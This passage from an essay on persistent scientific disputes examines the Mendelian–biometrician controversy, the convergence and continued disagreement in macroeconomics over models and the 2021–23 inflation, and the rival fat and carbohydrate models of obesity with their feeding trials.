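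After 1909 it becomes harder to blame the schools' continued division on missing evidence. Few people seem to have read the relevant work. Yule's 1906 note was little more than two pages long and attracted little attention. Weinberg developed a fuller theory in 1909 and 1910 that included environmental effects, but his papers were difficult and written in German. The magazine Discover reports that Bateson could not follow the biometricians' mathematics, and that Fisher believed he had the solution by 1911 but wrote it up only in 1916.

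Fisher then sent the paper that would unite the two schools to the Royal Society of London, which asked a Mendelian, Punnett, and a biometrician, Pearson, to review it. Davis describes both reports as dismissive. Punnett compared the work to problems about "weightless elephants upon frictionless surfaces". Pearson thought the decision should depend on whether Mendelians found the assumptions plausible. Fisher withdrew the paper, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh published it two years later.

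Historians have offered broader explanations. William Provine, whose 1971 book brought the controversy to wide attention, emphasised the participants' strong personalities along with their scientific arguments. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes considered this insufficient and looked to social interests, connecting Pearson's statistics with his eugenics and the ambitions of a rising professional class, and Bateson's views with a more conservative outlook. Robert Olby doubted that such an analysis could explain the earlier quarrel between Bateson and Weldon, even if it worked for Bateson and Pearson. It also does not easily explain why Yule, who came from Pearson's department, reached a different conclusion.

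Nils Roll-Hansen, another critic of the sociological account, gave more weight to evidence, particularly an experiment by the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen. Johannsen found in 1903 that among beans descended from a single self-fertilising plant, heavy and light beans produced offspring of the same average weight. This suggested that much of the variation biometricians measured was not heritable. Johannsen tried to persuade both sides that their approaches were compatible, but failed.

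Some historians have treated the dispute as a mistake, and the philosopher David Hull called it an "inexplicable embarrassment". Nordmann, in *Darwinians at War*, objects that the two sides held incompatible views about how to continue Darwin's work, even though their results later turned out to fit together. That seems right for the early years, when Pearson wanted accurate description and Bateson wanted causes. Personal hostility better explains the later delay, but only partly, because Weinberg was neglected too and had no part in the quarrel.

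### How many schools there were

Shan argues that the two schools described so far were never clearly separate, citing three people whom historians usually class as biometricians. Yule thought Mendelism and biometry might both form part of a future theory, and did not accept the specific laws of Galton and Pearson. Darbishire came to believe that Mendelism was true of individuals and biometry of populations. He wrote a fable about the 1904 meeting in which a young man suggests that both sides might be right and pleases neither. Even Weldon began a book in 1904 meant to combine statistical description with a mechanism of heredity, drawing on studies of cells and embryos.

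The dispute in England was only part of the research on heredity. In other countries, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently developed the theory that chromosomes carry hereditary factors, and Johannsen introduced the word "gene" and the distinction between an organism's hereditary constitution and its visible traits. He developed these concepts partly in answer to criticism from Pearson and Weldon. Groups exchanged results and objections even while the leaders in England barely spoke to each other.

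Shan rejects the common description of Mendelism and biometry as two paradigms, because neither had an explicit set of commitments that all its members shared. In Kuhn's terms, Shan considers the controversy part of a pre-paradigmatic period, which ended when Thomas Hunt Morgan's group established classical genetics in the 1910s. Nordmann, by contrast, places both sides within a research programme that Darwin had founded. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Nordmann is writing about evolution and Shan about heredity. The same people could share a problem in the study of evolution without having a common foundation in the study of heredity.

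Shan's examples make the count of schools unreliable. An observer in 1904 could have found two schools, half a dozen lines of research or a single Darwinian programme, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The examples do not show that the labels were meaningless, because Shan accepts that a real debate took place, and members of the same school often disagree among themselves.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

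Weldon died of pneumonia in 1906, aged 46, after months of overwork on the controversy. The biometricians lost their most prominent biologist, and the public fighting subsided, although Pearson and Bateson remained hostile for another decade. Weldon's death seems to fit the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, but we cannot tell from a single case what would have happened had he lived.

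Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the idea with data from modern biomedical research. Of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They defined a narrow subfield around each paper that one of these scientists had published in the last five years of life as last author, the position usually reserved for the head of the laboratory. To find related papers, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and subject terms, and ignores citations and collaborations.

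This produced 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each at the time of the death. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues selected 31,142 subfields associated with 5,809 eminent scientists who were still alive, matching them to the first group by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. Publication rates in the two groups had followed similar paths until the death, which makes it more plausible that the death caused the later differences.

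After the scientist's death, former co-authors published less in the subfield, and everyone else published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. Most of this growth came from newcomers to the subfield rather than established competitors. The newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

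Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals. It seems more likely that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered a field after a star's death if the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

The findings concern small subfields of a science with an accepted framework, and the paper cautions against applying them to fields that are organised differently. The study also measured new activity and citations, not whether a dispute ended. Fisher resembles the newcomers in the study, since he was a young mathematician from outside both schools, but he submitted his paper ten years after Weldon's death, and Pearson was still alive to review it. Weldon's unfinished book further complicates Planck's claim, because his death removed a determined critic of Mendelism who was also trying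 to reconcile it with biometry. The biometricians' statistical methods outlived both Weldon and Pearson, which would be surprising if the group had been only a personal school.

### What the losing side had seen

The historian Gregory Radick has argued that the Mendelians' victory had drawbacks. He thinks the two approaches had comparable potential around 1905, and that on some questions Weldon was closer than Bateson to what biologists now believe. *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’*, a history of genetics in mental health science, summarises Radick's contrast between Bateson, who treated genes as the most important factor in inheritance, and Weldon, who preferred a more complex account in which context mattered.

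Most American pupils learn Mendel's principles, but many students reach graduate school without having met a model in which many genes contribute to a disease. Davis attributes this gap directly to the early split between the two schools of genetics. The link is plausible, but later influences on American teaching could have contributed as much, and Davis offers no evidence to separate their effects from those of the split.

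Radick's claim about what might have happened cannot be tested directly, but Fisher's paper gives it some support. The statistical study of continuous traits survived the merger. However, Fisher treated dominance much like random error in measurement and only touched on interactions between different factors. This made the mathematics manageable, but Weldon's question of how the effect of one factor depends on everything around it became a minor part of the new theory.

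## Macroeconomics: agreement on method without agreement on answers

Macroeconomics is the study of whole economies, especially of why output, employment and prices rise and fall. In the 1970s and 1980s its schools were about as hostile to each other as the Mendelians and the biometricians had been. By the early 2000s most of their members built models in much the same way, and some leading figures declared the dispute over. Yet economists with the same training and data still gave opposite explanations of the inflation that began in 2021.

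### The rival schools

In the 1960s the main division was between Keynesians and monetarists. Keynesians thought that changes in total spending cause booms and recessions and that governments can moderate both. They built large statistical models to predict the short-run effects of policy, and chose the equations mostly for their fit with past data. Monetarists such as Milton Friedman doubted that anyone could model the short run reliably. They relied on the long-run predictions of economic theory, graphs of how money and other quantities had moved together, and historical narrative. Woodford recalls in *Convergence in Macroeconomics* that the two schools "frequently argued past one another" because they had different conceptions of economics.

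In the 1970s Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent led the new classical school, which assumed rational expectations, meaning that people use the information they have, including what they know about government policy, and do not keep making the same mistake. Edward Prescott and others extended this approach with real business cycle models, in which recessions are an efficient response to changes in technology and monetary policy hardly affects output. New Keynesians thought the older Keynesian view of recessions was basically right but needed better foundations. They studied, for example, why firms are slow to change their prices when demand falls.

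*The State of Macro* (Blanchard, 2008) compares the field in these years to a battlefield. New classicals accused new Keynesians of clinging to discredited theories, and new Keynesians accused them of ignoring basic facts for the sake of a beautiful model. The two sides also judged work by different standards. According to Woodford, the new classicals and real business cycle theorists insisted on a coherent theory, even without statistical validation, while Keynesian modellers insisted on statistical tests, even if theory barely constrained their equations. Neither side could easily refute the other, because each could dismiss the other's evidence as the wrong kind.

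### The Lucas critique

The new classicals' most influential argument came in 1976, when Lucas criticised how economists used statistical models to evaluate policy. Those economists assumed that relations in past data would hold under a new policy. Lucas objected that people act on their expectations, which depend on the policy.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when people predict inflation correctly, and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds their expectations:

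u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. For years the central bank has aimed for 2 per cent inflation and has missed by up to two points in either direction, so people expect 2 per cent. A statistician who examines these years finds 7 per cent unemployment when inflation was zero, 6 per cent when it was 2, and 5 per cent when it was 4. The line through these points is

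u = 7 − 0.5π

The government wants to bring unemployment down to 4 per cent. According to the line, 6 per cent inflation would achieve this, so the bank makes that its new target. The policy may work briefly. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent while inflation stays higher than before. The line has moved to u = 9 − 0.5π. The bank would now need 10 per cent inflation to reach 4 per cent unemployment, and people would eventually come to expect that too.

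The first equation was true throughout, while the statistician's line held only under the old policy. Economists call relations like the first equation structural, and macroeconomists of all schools came to accept that they need such relations to predict what a new policy will do. If prices and wages adjust slowly, even a policy that everybody anticipates can affect output, so economists abandoned the conclusion, which some early commentators had drawn from the critique, that governments cannot stabilise the economy at all. Economists still have to learn from data how far any particular relation will shift.

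### A synthesis in three equations

Goodfriend and King (1997), in *The New Neoclassical Synthesis and the Role of Monetary Policy*, began by noting that people commonly portrayed macroeconomics as "in intellectual disarray". They described a synthesis that drew on all the schools. It took rational expectations and planning over time from Lucas, and applied them to the pricing decisions central to Keynesian models and to the consumption and investment decisions central to real business cycle models. It also took ideas about the theory and practice of monetary policy from the monetarists.

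The basic version, known as the new Keynesian model, has three equations. Let x be the output gap, which is the percentage difference between actual output and what output would be if all prices adjusted freely. Let r be the real interest rate, which is the ordinary interest rate minus expected inflation. The first equation describes spending:

x = xᵉ − s(r − r*)

People spend more today if they expect a stronger economy in future (xᵉ). They spend less if the real interest rate is above its normal level r*, because saving then pays better. The number s measures how strongly they respond. The second equation describes inflation:

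π = πᵉ + kx

Firms change their prices only from time to time, so they raise them by more if they expect inflation or if strong demand is pushing up their costs. In the full model the effect of expected inflation is very slightly less than one for one. The third equation is the central bank's rule, often called a Taylor rule after the economist John Taylor:

r = r* + a(π − π*) + bx

The bank raises the real interest rate when inflation is above its target π* or when the output gap is positive.

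Suppose that s = 1, k = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, that the target is 2 per cent, and that people expect the bank to meet it. Optimism then adds 3 per cent to spending. If the bank did not react, output would be 3 per cent too high and inflation would be 2.6 per cent. Under the rule, the bank raises the real interest rate by one percentage point, which limits the output gap to 2 per cent and inflation to 2.4 per cent.

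Now suppose that spending is normal but people expect 4 per cent inflation. The bank raises the real interest rate by about 0.7 points and output falls 0.7 per cent below normal, but inflation is still almost 3.9 per cent. To bring it down to 2 per cent immediately, the bank would have to push output 10 per cent below normal. These calculations show why central banks care so much about being believed, although they hold expectations fixed, whereas the full model solves for expectations and policy together.

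Blanchard called the first two equations "patently false". The spending equation ignores investment and assumes that consumers respond to interest rates in a way that is hard to detect. The inflation equation gives no role to past inflation, which seems strongly at odds with the data. Economists used the model anyway because it was simple and let them compare policies by their effects on people's welfare. Larger models of this type include investment, slow-moving wages and many kinds of random disturbance. Macroeconomists call these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, and by 2008 nearly every central bank had one or wanted one.

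### Convergence and the crisis of 2008

In August 2008 Blanchard wrote that "the state of macro is good". He thought facts had gradually forced the schools together. For example, stock prices and output respond to interest rates much more than they would if all prices adjusted freely. By 2007 even Lucas was publishing research on slow-moving prices.

Woodford listed five points of wide agreement:

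1. Models should rest on a consistent account of how households and firms behave over time.
2. Economists should test the models they use for policy against data.
3. Expectations should change in a model when policy changes.
4. Causes other than monetary policy, such as changes in technology, are an important source of fluctuations.
5. Central banks can control inflation.

The first three points concern method and the last two concern the economy itself. Each school had given something up. Keynesians had conceded to the monetarists that central banks can control inflation, but hardly anyone still blamed most recessions on random changes in monetary policy. Macroeconomists had adopted the new classical standards for building models, but Lucas and Sargent had been wrong to say that Keynesian models were beyond repair.

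These two declarations were not fully independent. Blanchard had organised a session on convergence at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2008, partly to check whether he was "totally delusional", and Woodford wrote his paper for it. In another paper for the session, V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan argued that new Keynesian models were not yet useful for policy analysis. Blanchard thought the convergence in method was beyond dispute, but that people might question the convergence in how economists explained events.

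He also thought there was "such a thing as too much convergence". Macroeconomic articles had begun to follow rules as strict as those of a haiku: take the standard model, add one new feature and run a simulation. Modellers often added features only to improve the fit, and others then copied them with little discussion. This is close to what Masterman had feared about fashionable techniques.

Blanchard wrote during the financial crisis and acknowledged that the basic model treated finance inadequately. He observed in a footnote that the turmoil in financial markets had not yet made output more volatile. Lehman Brothers failed the next month, and the recession became the worst since the 1930s. In 2009 Paul Krugman argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that economists had mistaken mathematical beauty for truth, and Paul De Grauwe wrote that the science of macroeconomics was "in deep trouble".

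In *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?*, Reis (2017) replied that such critics were attacking a caricature. As evidence, he described the work of eight recent graduates whom the *Review of Economic Studies* had selected for a tour of European universities. They studied mortgages, bank losses, job insecurity and government debt, often with detailed data on households or firms. Reis acknowledged that their dissertations were among the best and that all eight were probably in the mainstream. His sample is therefore better evidence of what the field rewards than of what most macroeconomists do.

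Other economists proposed changes to the standard model. According to Conversable Economist's *What's Wrong with Macro* (2018), David Vines and Samuel Wills drew four recommendations from a collection of essays: give finance a larger role, include different kinds of households and firms, find better foundations for their behaviour, and limit the use of rational expectations. Of the features these would change, rational expectations comes closest to what Lakatos would have called the programme's hard core. DSGE modellers had already begun making the first two changes, and most kept the overall approach.

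### Romer's charge

Romer (2016) made a harsher accusation in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*. Paul Romer, who had known the field's leaders for decades, wrote that macroeconomics had been going backwards for more than thirty years. He thought that a field based on mathematical theory can fail when admiration for a few talented people who have made real contributions turns into deference. Researchers then follow these leaders' guidance on what to work on, so they no longer need evidence to coordinate their efforts. In the terms of the four questions, Romer was describing a personal school, and he named Lucas, Prescott and Sargent as its leaders.

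One of Romer's examples is a 2003 speech in which Lucas endorsed Prescott's estimate that changes in technology cause 84 per cent of the variation in output. John Cochrane had already reported that the margin of error ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and Romer could explain the endorsement only as loyalty to a friend.

Romer also proposed a test based on what happened after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in August 1979. The real interest rate soon rose from about zero to about 5 per cent, two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8 per cent and inflation fell sharply. Romer regarded this as the cleanest available evidence that monetary policy matters. Yet when Frank Smets and Raf Wouters fitted a well-known DSGE model to data that included these years, they attributed only a small part of the variation in output and inflation to monetary policy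 shocks.

Woodford had already given a partial answer. In such models a monetary policy shock is a departure from the central bank's usual rule. Shocks can be unimportant even if the rule has large effects, because the rule determines how the economy responds to everything else. But Volcker's policy is hard to see as continuing a usual rule, so Romer's objection still partly holds.

### The identification problem

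Romer's technical criticism is about identification, or working out causes from data in which all the variables change at once. In his labour market example, employers want fewer hours of work when wages rise and workers offer more, but economists observe only the wages and hours that result from both.

Suppose that wages and hours vary by equal percentages from year to year and are uncorrelated, and that the disturbances to employers and to workers are independent. Let b be the percentage by which employers cut hours when wages rise by 1 per cent, and let c be the percentage by which workers increase the hours they offer. Any two values that satisfy

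b × c = 1

will fit these data exactly. If c is 2, then b is 0.5, and a law that raised wages by 10 per cent would cut the hours employers want by about 5 per cent. If c is 0.5, then b is 2 and the cut would be about 20 per cent. More data of the same kind would not help. An economist who assumes a value for c gets a precise estimate of b, but all the information that separates the two answers comes from the assumption.

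The problem grows quickly in larger models. Romer calculated that a general linear model with seven variables, the number Smets and Wouters used, has 7² = 49 parameters, but the averages in the data give only seven equations to determine them. The other 42 parameters have to come from somewhere else, or 91 if expectations also affect behaviour. Smets and Wouters estimated only 36 parameters, because economic theory ruled out most of the possibilities. This does not fully answer Romer, who wanted evidence that the theoretical restrictions were true. Modellers also supply a prior for each parameter, a range of values they consider plausible in advance. Romer pointed out that a narrow prior on one parameter can determine the estimate of another, just as assuming c determines b.

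Many macroeconomists accepted this part of the criticism. Blanchard had made some of it himself in 2008, when he complained that modellers often borrowed their priors from one another and that these priors had little basis in fact when traced back.

Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, also largely agreed with Romer about method. But in *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* (2016), he called it "extremely misleading" to blame admiration for three people. Several research agendas had flourished without their support, and sometimes against their opposition, while the mainstream had ignored some of their own later ideas. He blamed the profession's preference for all-purpose models, which many researchers can use to answer many questions, over the messier and less credited work of learning how people form expectations. This explanation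 fits the history better than Romer's, since Prescott's view that money hardly matters had lost most of its support by 2008.

In *On DSGE Models*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) defended DSGE models but conceded that macroeconomic data cannot distinguish between many of them, even when they imply different answers to policy questions. They thought data on individual households and firms could distinguish between them. Such data had already helped discredit real business cycle models, which assumed that people can borrow and insure themselves perfectly.

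Real business cycle models also imply that an unexpected change in interest rates leaves output unchanged. Christiano and colleagues reported 700 versions of a statistical test of this prediction, using five specifications and 140 starting dates. In most of them, output rose gradually after an unexpected rate cut and then fell back. The rival schools therefore had a shared test, and its results counted against the real business cycle school.

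### What caused the inflation of 2021 to 2023

US inflation began rising sharply in the first half of 2021 and peaked in the second quarter of 2022. Congress had passed three pandemic spending packages worth about $5 trillion in total, and economists had disagreed about how much inflation would follow. Optimists expected little, because prices had responded only weakly to low unemployment in the past. Pessimists, including Blanchard and Lawrence Summers, feared that the spending would overheat the labour market and drive up wages, and then prices. Inflation rose even more than the pessimists had forecast.

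Blanchard then examined the episode with Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), they concluded that the pessimists had been right about inflation but mostly wrong about its initial source. Their model has four equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run expectations of inflation. The wage equation, estimated on data from 1990 to 2019, predicted wage growth during the pandemic reasonably well, so the relation had not shifted much. An increase from 1.0 to 1.5 vacancies per unemployed worker eventually raises wage growth by only about 0.64 percentage points. Most of the early inflation came from energy prices, food prices and shortages of goods such as cars.

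They measured shortages by the number of Google searches for the word "shortage", which explained prices much better than the standard supply-chain measures they tried. This index had barely moved before 2020, so they had to include the pandemic years when they estimated the price equation. That equation's close fit to inflation in those years is therefore weaker evidence than the success of the wage equation.

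Ten other central banks later applied the model to their own economies. Bernanke and Blanchard (2024) summarised the results and found that tight labour markets "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff", according to Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024). Wages became more important later, as the shocks to energy and food prices faded.

Giannone and Primiceri (2024), in *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a statistical model of output and prices, estimated on data from 1997 to 2019. They attributed changes to demand when output and prices moved in the same direction, and to supply when the two moved in opposite directions. On this basis, demand accounted for more than half of the rise and fall in US inflation, and for an even larger share in the euro area.

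The result depends heavily on how central banks behaved before 2020. They responded firmly to inflation, so a supply shock reduced output a good deal but raised prices only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation is 5 points above target, output is 2 per cent below trend, and demand adds half a point of inflation for every 1 per cent it adds to output. The division between supply and demand then depends on how much inflation a supply shock adds for every 1 per cent it takes off output.

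| Inflation per 1 per cent of output lost to supply | Effect of supply | Effect of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | Output −8%, inflation +2 points | Output +6%, inflation +3 points |
| 1 point | Output −4%, inflation +4 points | Output +2%, inflation +1 point |

Demand causes 60 per cent of the extra inflation in the first row and 20 per cent in the second. If central banks became more tolerant of inflation during the pandemic, the second row could be right even though the first describes the earlier data. Giannone and Primiceri considered this other instance of the Lucas critique and thought it would change their interpretation very little, because greater tolerance of inflation is a kind of expansionary policy and so belongs with demand.

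Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a cause. Bernanke and Blanchard mostly took energy and food prices as given and asked what followed from them, while Giannone and Primiceri treated the rise in energy prices as a result of strong demand. Bernanke and Blanchard partly agreed. They found that a common trend explained 66 per cent of the variation in the prices of 19 commodities. Since bad weather or a new mine affects only some commodities, they thought such a broad movement probably reflected global demand.

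The two studies still have different implications for policy. Central banks conventionally tolerate inflation from supply shocks and suppress inflation from demand. But Giannone and Primiceri did not conclude that the European Central Bank should have followed this convention. They estimated that keeping inflation near 2 per cent would have left economic activity in 2024 about 5 per cent lower.

The argument has continued. Bernanke and Blanchard (2025) kept their original conclusion when a journal published their paper. In a European Central Bank working paper, Barauskaitė Griškevičienė, Brand and Nguyen (2026) were still dividing euro area inflation among policy, other sources of demand, energy and other sources of supply.

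### Why the disputes continue

Macroeconomists cannot run controlled experiments on whole economies, so they have to wait for events that come close to an experiment. No two historical episodes are exactly alike, as Christiano and colleagues note. Paul Romer relied on the recession of the late 1930s until Christina and David Romer showed that it was a less clean test than it had seemed. He then relied mainly on Volcker's policy as evidence.

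The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was the first episode of its kind in the United States and the euro area since the 1970s. Evidence from additional countries is of limited help because they all went through the same pandemic and the same rise in world energy prices, so the ten central banks that used Bernanke and Blanchard's model did not provide ten independent tests. Giannone and Primiceri thought the similarity between American and European inflation was unlikely to be a coincidence and attributed it to strong demand in both places, but a shared energy shock could also explain it.

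Political stakes may make agreement harder. The more the inflation came from demand rather than supply, the more blame falls on the spending packages that Presidents Trump and Biden signed and on the central banks that were slow to respond. It is hard to say how much this influences economists' conclusions. Blanchard, at least, had warned publicly that the spending would overheat the labour market, and then helped to show that most of the early inflation had other causes.

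## Nutrition science: rivalry that survived direct tests

Unlike macroeconomists, nutrition scientists can run controlled experiments. They can house volunteers on a hospital ward, weigh every meal and measure how much energy people burn. Yet they have argued since the 1950s about whether fat or carbohydrate does more harm. Some of the rivals planned an experiment together and then disagreed about its result.

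### From Keys and Yudkin to the low-carbohydrate diet

In the 1950s the American physiologist Ancel Keys argued that saturated fat, which is common in meat and butter, raises blood cholesterol and so causes heart disease. His Seven Countries Study followed nearly 13,000 men and found more heart disease in populations that ate more saturated fat. John Yudkin, a professor of nutrition in London, blamed sugar instead, and made his case to the public in *Pure, White and Deadly* (1972). Both men relied heavily on comparisons between countries, which could not easily separate the effects of saturated fat and sugar because people in richer countries tended to eat more of both.

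Keys had more influence on official advice. From the late 1970s the US government urged Americans to eat less fat, at first mainly to prevent heart disease and later also obesity, because a gram of fat contains more than twice as many calories as a gram of carbohydrate. Over the same period Americans ate more refined grains and sugar, and obesity rose quickly. Ludwig, Apovian and colleagues (2022), in *Competing paradigms of obesity pathogenesis*, cite this history as evidence against the low-fat advice but acknowledge that changes in physical activity and other habits may also have contributed to the rise in obesity.

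Diet-book writers have had their own, much noisier dispute. Robert Atkins told readers to avoid carbohydrate and Dean Ornish told them to avoid fat, and each attracted a following that looks like a personal school. A bookshop may stock dozens of such diets, but most are variations on a few ideas, so they do not amount to dozens of research agendas. Diet writing and research do overlap, however. David Ludwig, an endocrinologist at Boston Children's Hospital, publishes clinical research on carbohydrate and also writes diet books. One of his co-authors on the 2022 paper is the journalist Gary Taubes, whose books blame carbohydrate for obesity.

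### Two models of obesity

Researchers mostly debate two models of weight gain. According to the energy-balance model, people gain fat because they eat more than they burn. Its leading defender is Kevin Hall, who ran feeding studies at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for many years. In the version that Hall and others published in 2022, the brain controls appetite mostly unconsciously, and cheap, convenient, energy-dense food leads people to overeat.

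The carbohydrate–insulin model reverses the usual order of cause and effect and proposes that people overeat because they are storing fat. Ludwig (2023) explains in *Carbohydrate-insulin model* that rapidly digested carbohydrate raises insulin relative to glucagon, a hormone with largely opposite effects. In this account, the change shifts energy into fat tissue and leaves less for the rest of the body, so people become hungrier and burn less energy.

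Both models obey the conservation of energy. Suppose someone needs 2,500 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) a day and eats that much. If hormones divert 15 kcal into fat, only 2,485 remain for everything else, so the person must eat 15 kcal more or burn 15 kcal less. Anyone who measures only intake and expenditure will find a 15 kcal surplus, just as if overeating had caused the gain. A daily surplus of that size adds roughly 0.6 kilograms of fat in a year, a typical rate when obesity develops slowly.

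Researchers can still distinguish the models by changing what people eat.

| Situation | Energy-balance model | Carbohydrate–insulin model |
|---|---|---|
| Same calories, less carbohydrate and more fat | Little change in energy burned or fat stored | More energy burned, less fat stored |
| Eating freely on a high-carbohydrate, low-fat diet | Lower intake if the food is bulky and low in energy | More hunger and higher intake |
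| People who secrete a lot of insulin | No specific prediction | Worse results on rapidly digested carbohydrate |

### The study that both sides planned

In 2012 Taubes and the physician Peter Attia founded the Nutrition Science Initiative to pay for better experiments on this question. They recruited several researchers who doubted the carbohydrate–insulin model, including Hall. In the resulting pilot study, 17 men with overweight or obesity lived on metabolic wards. They ate a high-carbohydrate, high-sugar diet for four weeks, then a ketogenic diet with the same calories and protein for another four. A ketogenic diet contains so little carbohydrate that the body burns mostly fat and produces substances called ketones.

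The men spent two days a week in sealed chambers that measured the energy they burned. *Mystery or method?* (Hall, 2019) explains that the protocol had set 150 kcal a day in advance as the smallest physiologically meaningful difference. On the last two chamber days of each diet, the men burned an average of 2,650 kcal a day on the ketogenic diet and 2,617 on the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all the chamber days, they burned 57 kcal a day more on the ketogenic diet, though this increase seemed to fade over time. *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (Hall, 2016) also reported that the men lost body fat more slowly after the switch, whereas the carbohydrate–insulin model had predicted faster loss.

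A second way of measuring energy use, the doubly labelled water method, gave a different result. People drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and researchers track how these disappear from the body to calculate how much carbon dioxide it produces. This measurement covered ordinary ward days as well as chamber days and showed an increase of about 151 kcal a day, almost exactly the threshold.

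To estimate how much energy a person burns from the carbon dioxide they produce, researchers need the respiratory quotient, the ratio of carbon dioxide produced to oxygen consumed. It is about 1.0 when a person burns only carbohydrate and 0.7 when they burn only fat. Hall's team had used the values from the chambers, where the men ate slightly more than they burned. But the men lost weight overall, so on other days they must have burned some of their own fat. This matters more on a high-carbohydrate diet, because people on a ketogenic diet burn mostly fat anyway. By the standard formula, an estimate of 3,000 kcal rises to about 3,140 if the true quotient is 0.85 rather than 0.90. A small correction to the estimate for the first, high-carbohydrate diet could therefore remove nearly all of the difference between the diets, and after Hall's team made one, the difference was no longer statistically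 significant.

Friedman and Appel (2019) reanalysed the public data, looking separately at the days outside the chambers, and concluded that the men had burned 200 to 300 kcal a day more on the ketogenic diet. Mark Friedman worked for the Nutrition Science Initiative. Hall replied that they had ignored the correction. With it, the difference outside the chambers was 185 kcal a day and not statistically significant. Hall also pointed to two men whose results looked physically impossible. One had apparently burned 1,741 kcal a day more than he ate while slightly gaining weight. Without these two, the difference fell to 59 kcal. Friedman and Appel objected that Hall's team had chosen whom to exclude after seeing the data.

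Hall's correction is well founded, and it is reasonable to distrust measurements that violate the conservation of energy. But the study was too small to settle the question outside the chambers. With all 17 men included, the 185 kcal difference has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −75 to 445 kcal, which includes both zero and three times the agreed threshold. Every man also ate the diets in the same order, so the study could not separate the effect of the ketogenic diet from anything else that changed over the eight weeks.

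### A year of dieting at home

The Nutrition Science Initiative was also involved in a much larger trial, according to Examine's *Low-fat vs. low-carb?*. In this $8 million trial, known as DIETFITS, Christopher Gardner of Stanford University and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 609 adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet for a year. *Proteomic profiles before and during weight loss* reports that participants attended 22 group sessions and were given no calorie limit. They began by cutting fat or digestible carbohydrate to 20 grams a day, then added some back until they reached the lowest level they thought they could maintain.

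The low-fat group lost 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0. *Beyond Calories* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −0.2 to 1.6 kilograms, so a large advantage for either diet is unlikely. Gardner and colleagues also tested the carbohydrate–insulin model's prediction that people who secreted more insulin would do better with less carbohydrate, but found no such pattern.

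Supporters of the model pointed out that the instructors had told both groups to avoid added sugar and refined grains, the foods that cause weight gain according to the model. *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss* reports that both diets reduced glycaemic load, a measure of how much a diet raises blood sugar. When researchers combined the two groups, changes in glycaemic load and added sugar predicted weight loss. That analysis is weaker than the original comparison because nobody had randomly assigned people to cut sugar by different amounts, and those who cut it most may have changed other habits too. Critics also noted that the low-carbohydrate group still got about 30 per cent of its energy from carbohydrate by the end of the year.

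The trial did not confirm the energy-balance model either. CSPI's *if the diet fits* points out that the trial did not test whether calories matter, since people who do not count calories may still eat fewer of them. The DIETFITS result is therefore useful to dieters, who can choose either diet, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations of obesity.

### Four numbers and two readings

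Hall and colleagues later tested the two models' predictions about appetite in *Effect of a plant-based, low-fat diet versus an animal-based, ketogenic diet (2021)*. Twenty adults lived at the NIH for four weeks and ate as much as they liked. They spent two weeks on each of two diets, in random order. One was plant-based, with 10 per cent of its energy from fat and 75 per cent from carbohydrate. The other was an animal-based ketogenic diet with these proportions reversed. People ate 689 kcal a day less on the low-fat diet and reported no more hunger, even though their insulin after a test meal was about three times as high.

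The ketogenic food contained twice as much energy per gram, so if energy density alone drove obesity, people eating it should have overeaten and gained fat. They did not, and Hall told The Hospitalist that both explanations of overeating seemed inadequate.

Ludwig joined Soto-Mota, Jansen and colleagues in reanalyzing the 16 participants whose data were public. *Physiologic Adaptation to Macronutrient Change Distorts Findings from Short Dietary Trials* (2023) reported that the order of the diets made a very large difference. The table shows average daily intake; the figures for the last two weeks are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

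| Group | First two weeks | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ketogenic diet first | 2,251 kcal (ketogenic) | 1,646 kcal (low-fat) |
| Low-fat diet first | 2,570 kcal (low-fat) | 3,415 kcal (ketogenic) |

Hall's original analysis compared each person's intake on the two diets, which means reading along the rows. Both groups ate less on the low-fat diet, by about 600 and 850 kcal. Soto-Mota and colleagues argued that the first diet had altered how people responded to the second, so only the first column gave a fair comparison. In that column, people on the ketogenic diet ate about 320 kcal less than people on the low-fat diet. The difference was not statistically significant over the full two weeks, but it was in the second week alone. Soto-Mota and colleagues concluded that the data tended to support the carbohydrate–insulin model.

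They put the carry-over from one diet to the next at 2,090 kcal, which is the difference between the totals of the two rows, apart from rounding. The first diet could have had lasting effects, or one group could have happened to contain people with larger appetites. A trial with two diets, two orders and no break between diets cannot separate these explanations, so there is good reason to distrust the size of the original result. The same problem weakens the claim that the trial supports Ludwig's side, because that claim rests on a comparison between two very small groups.

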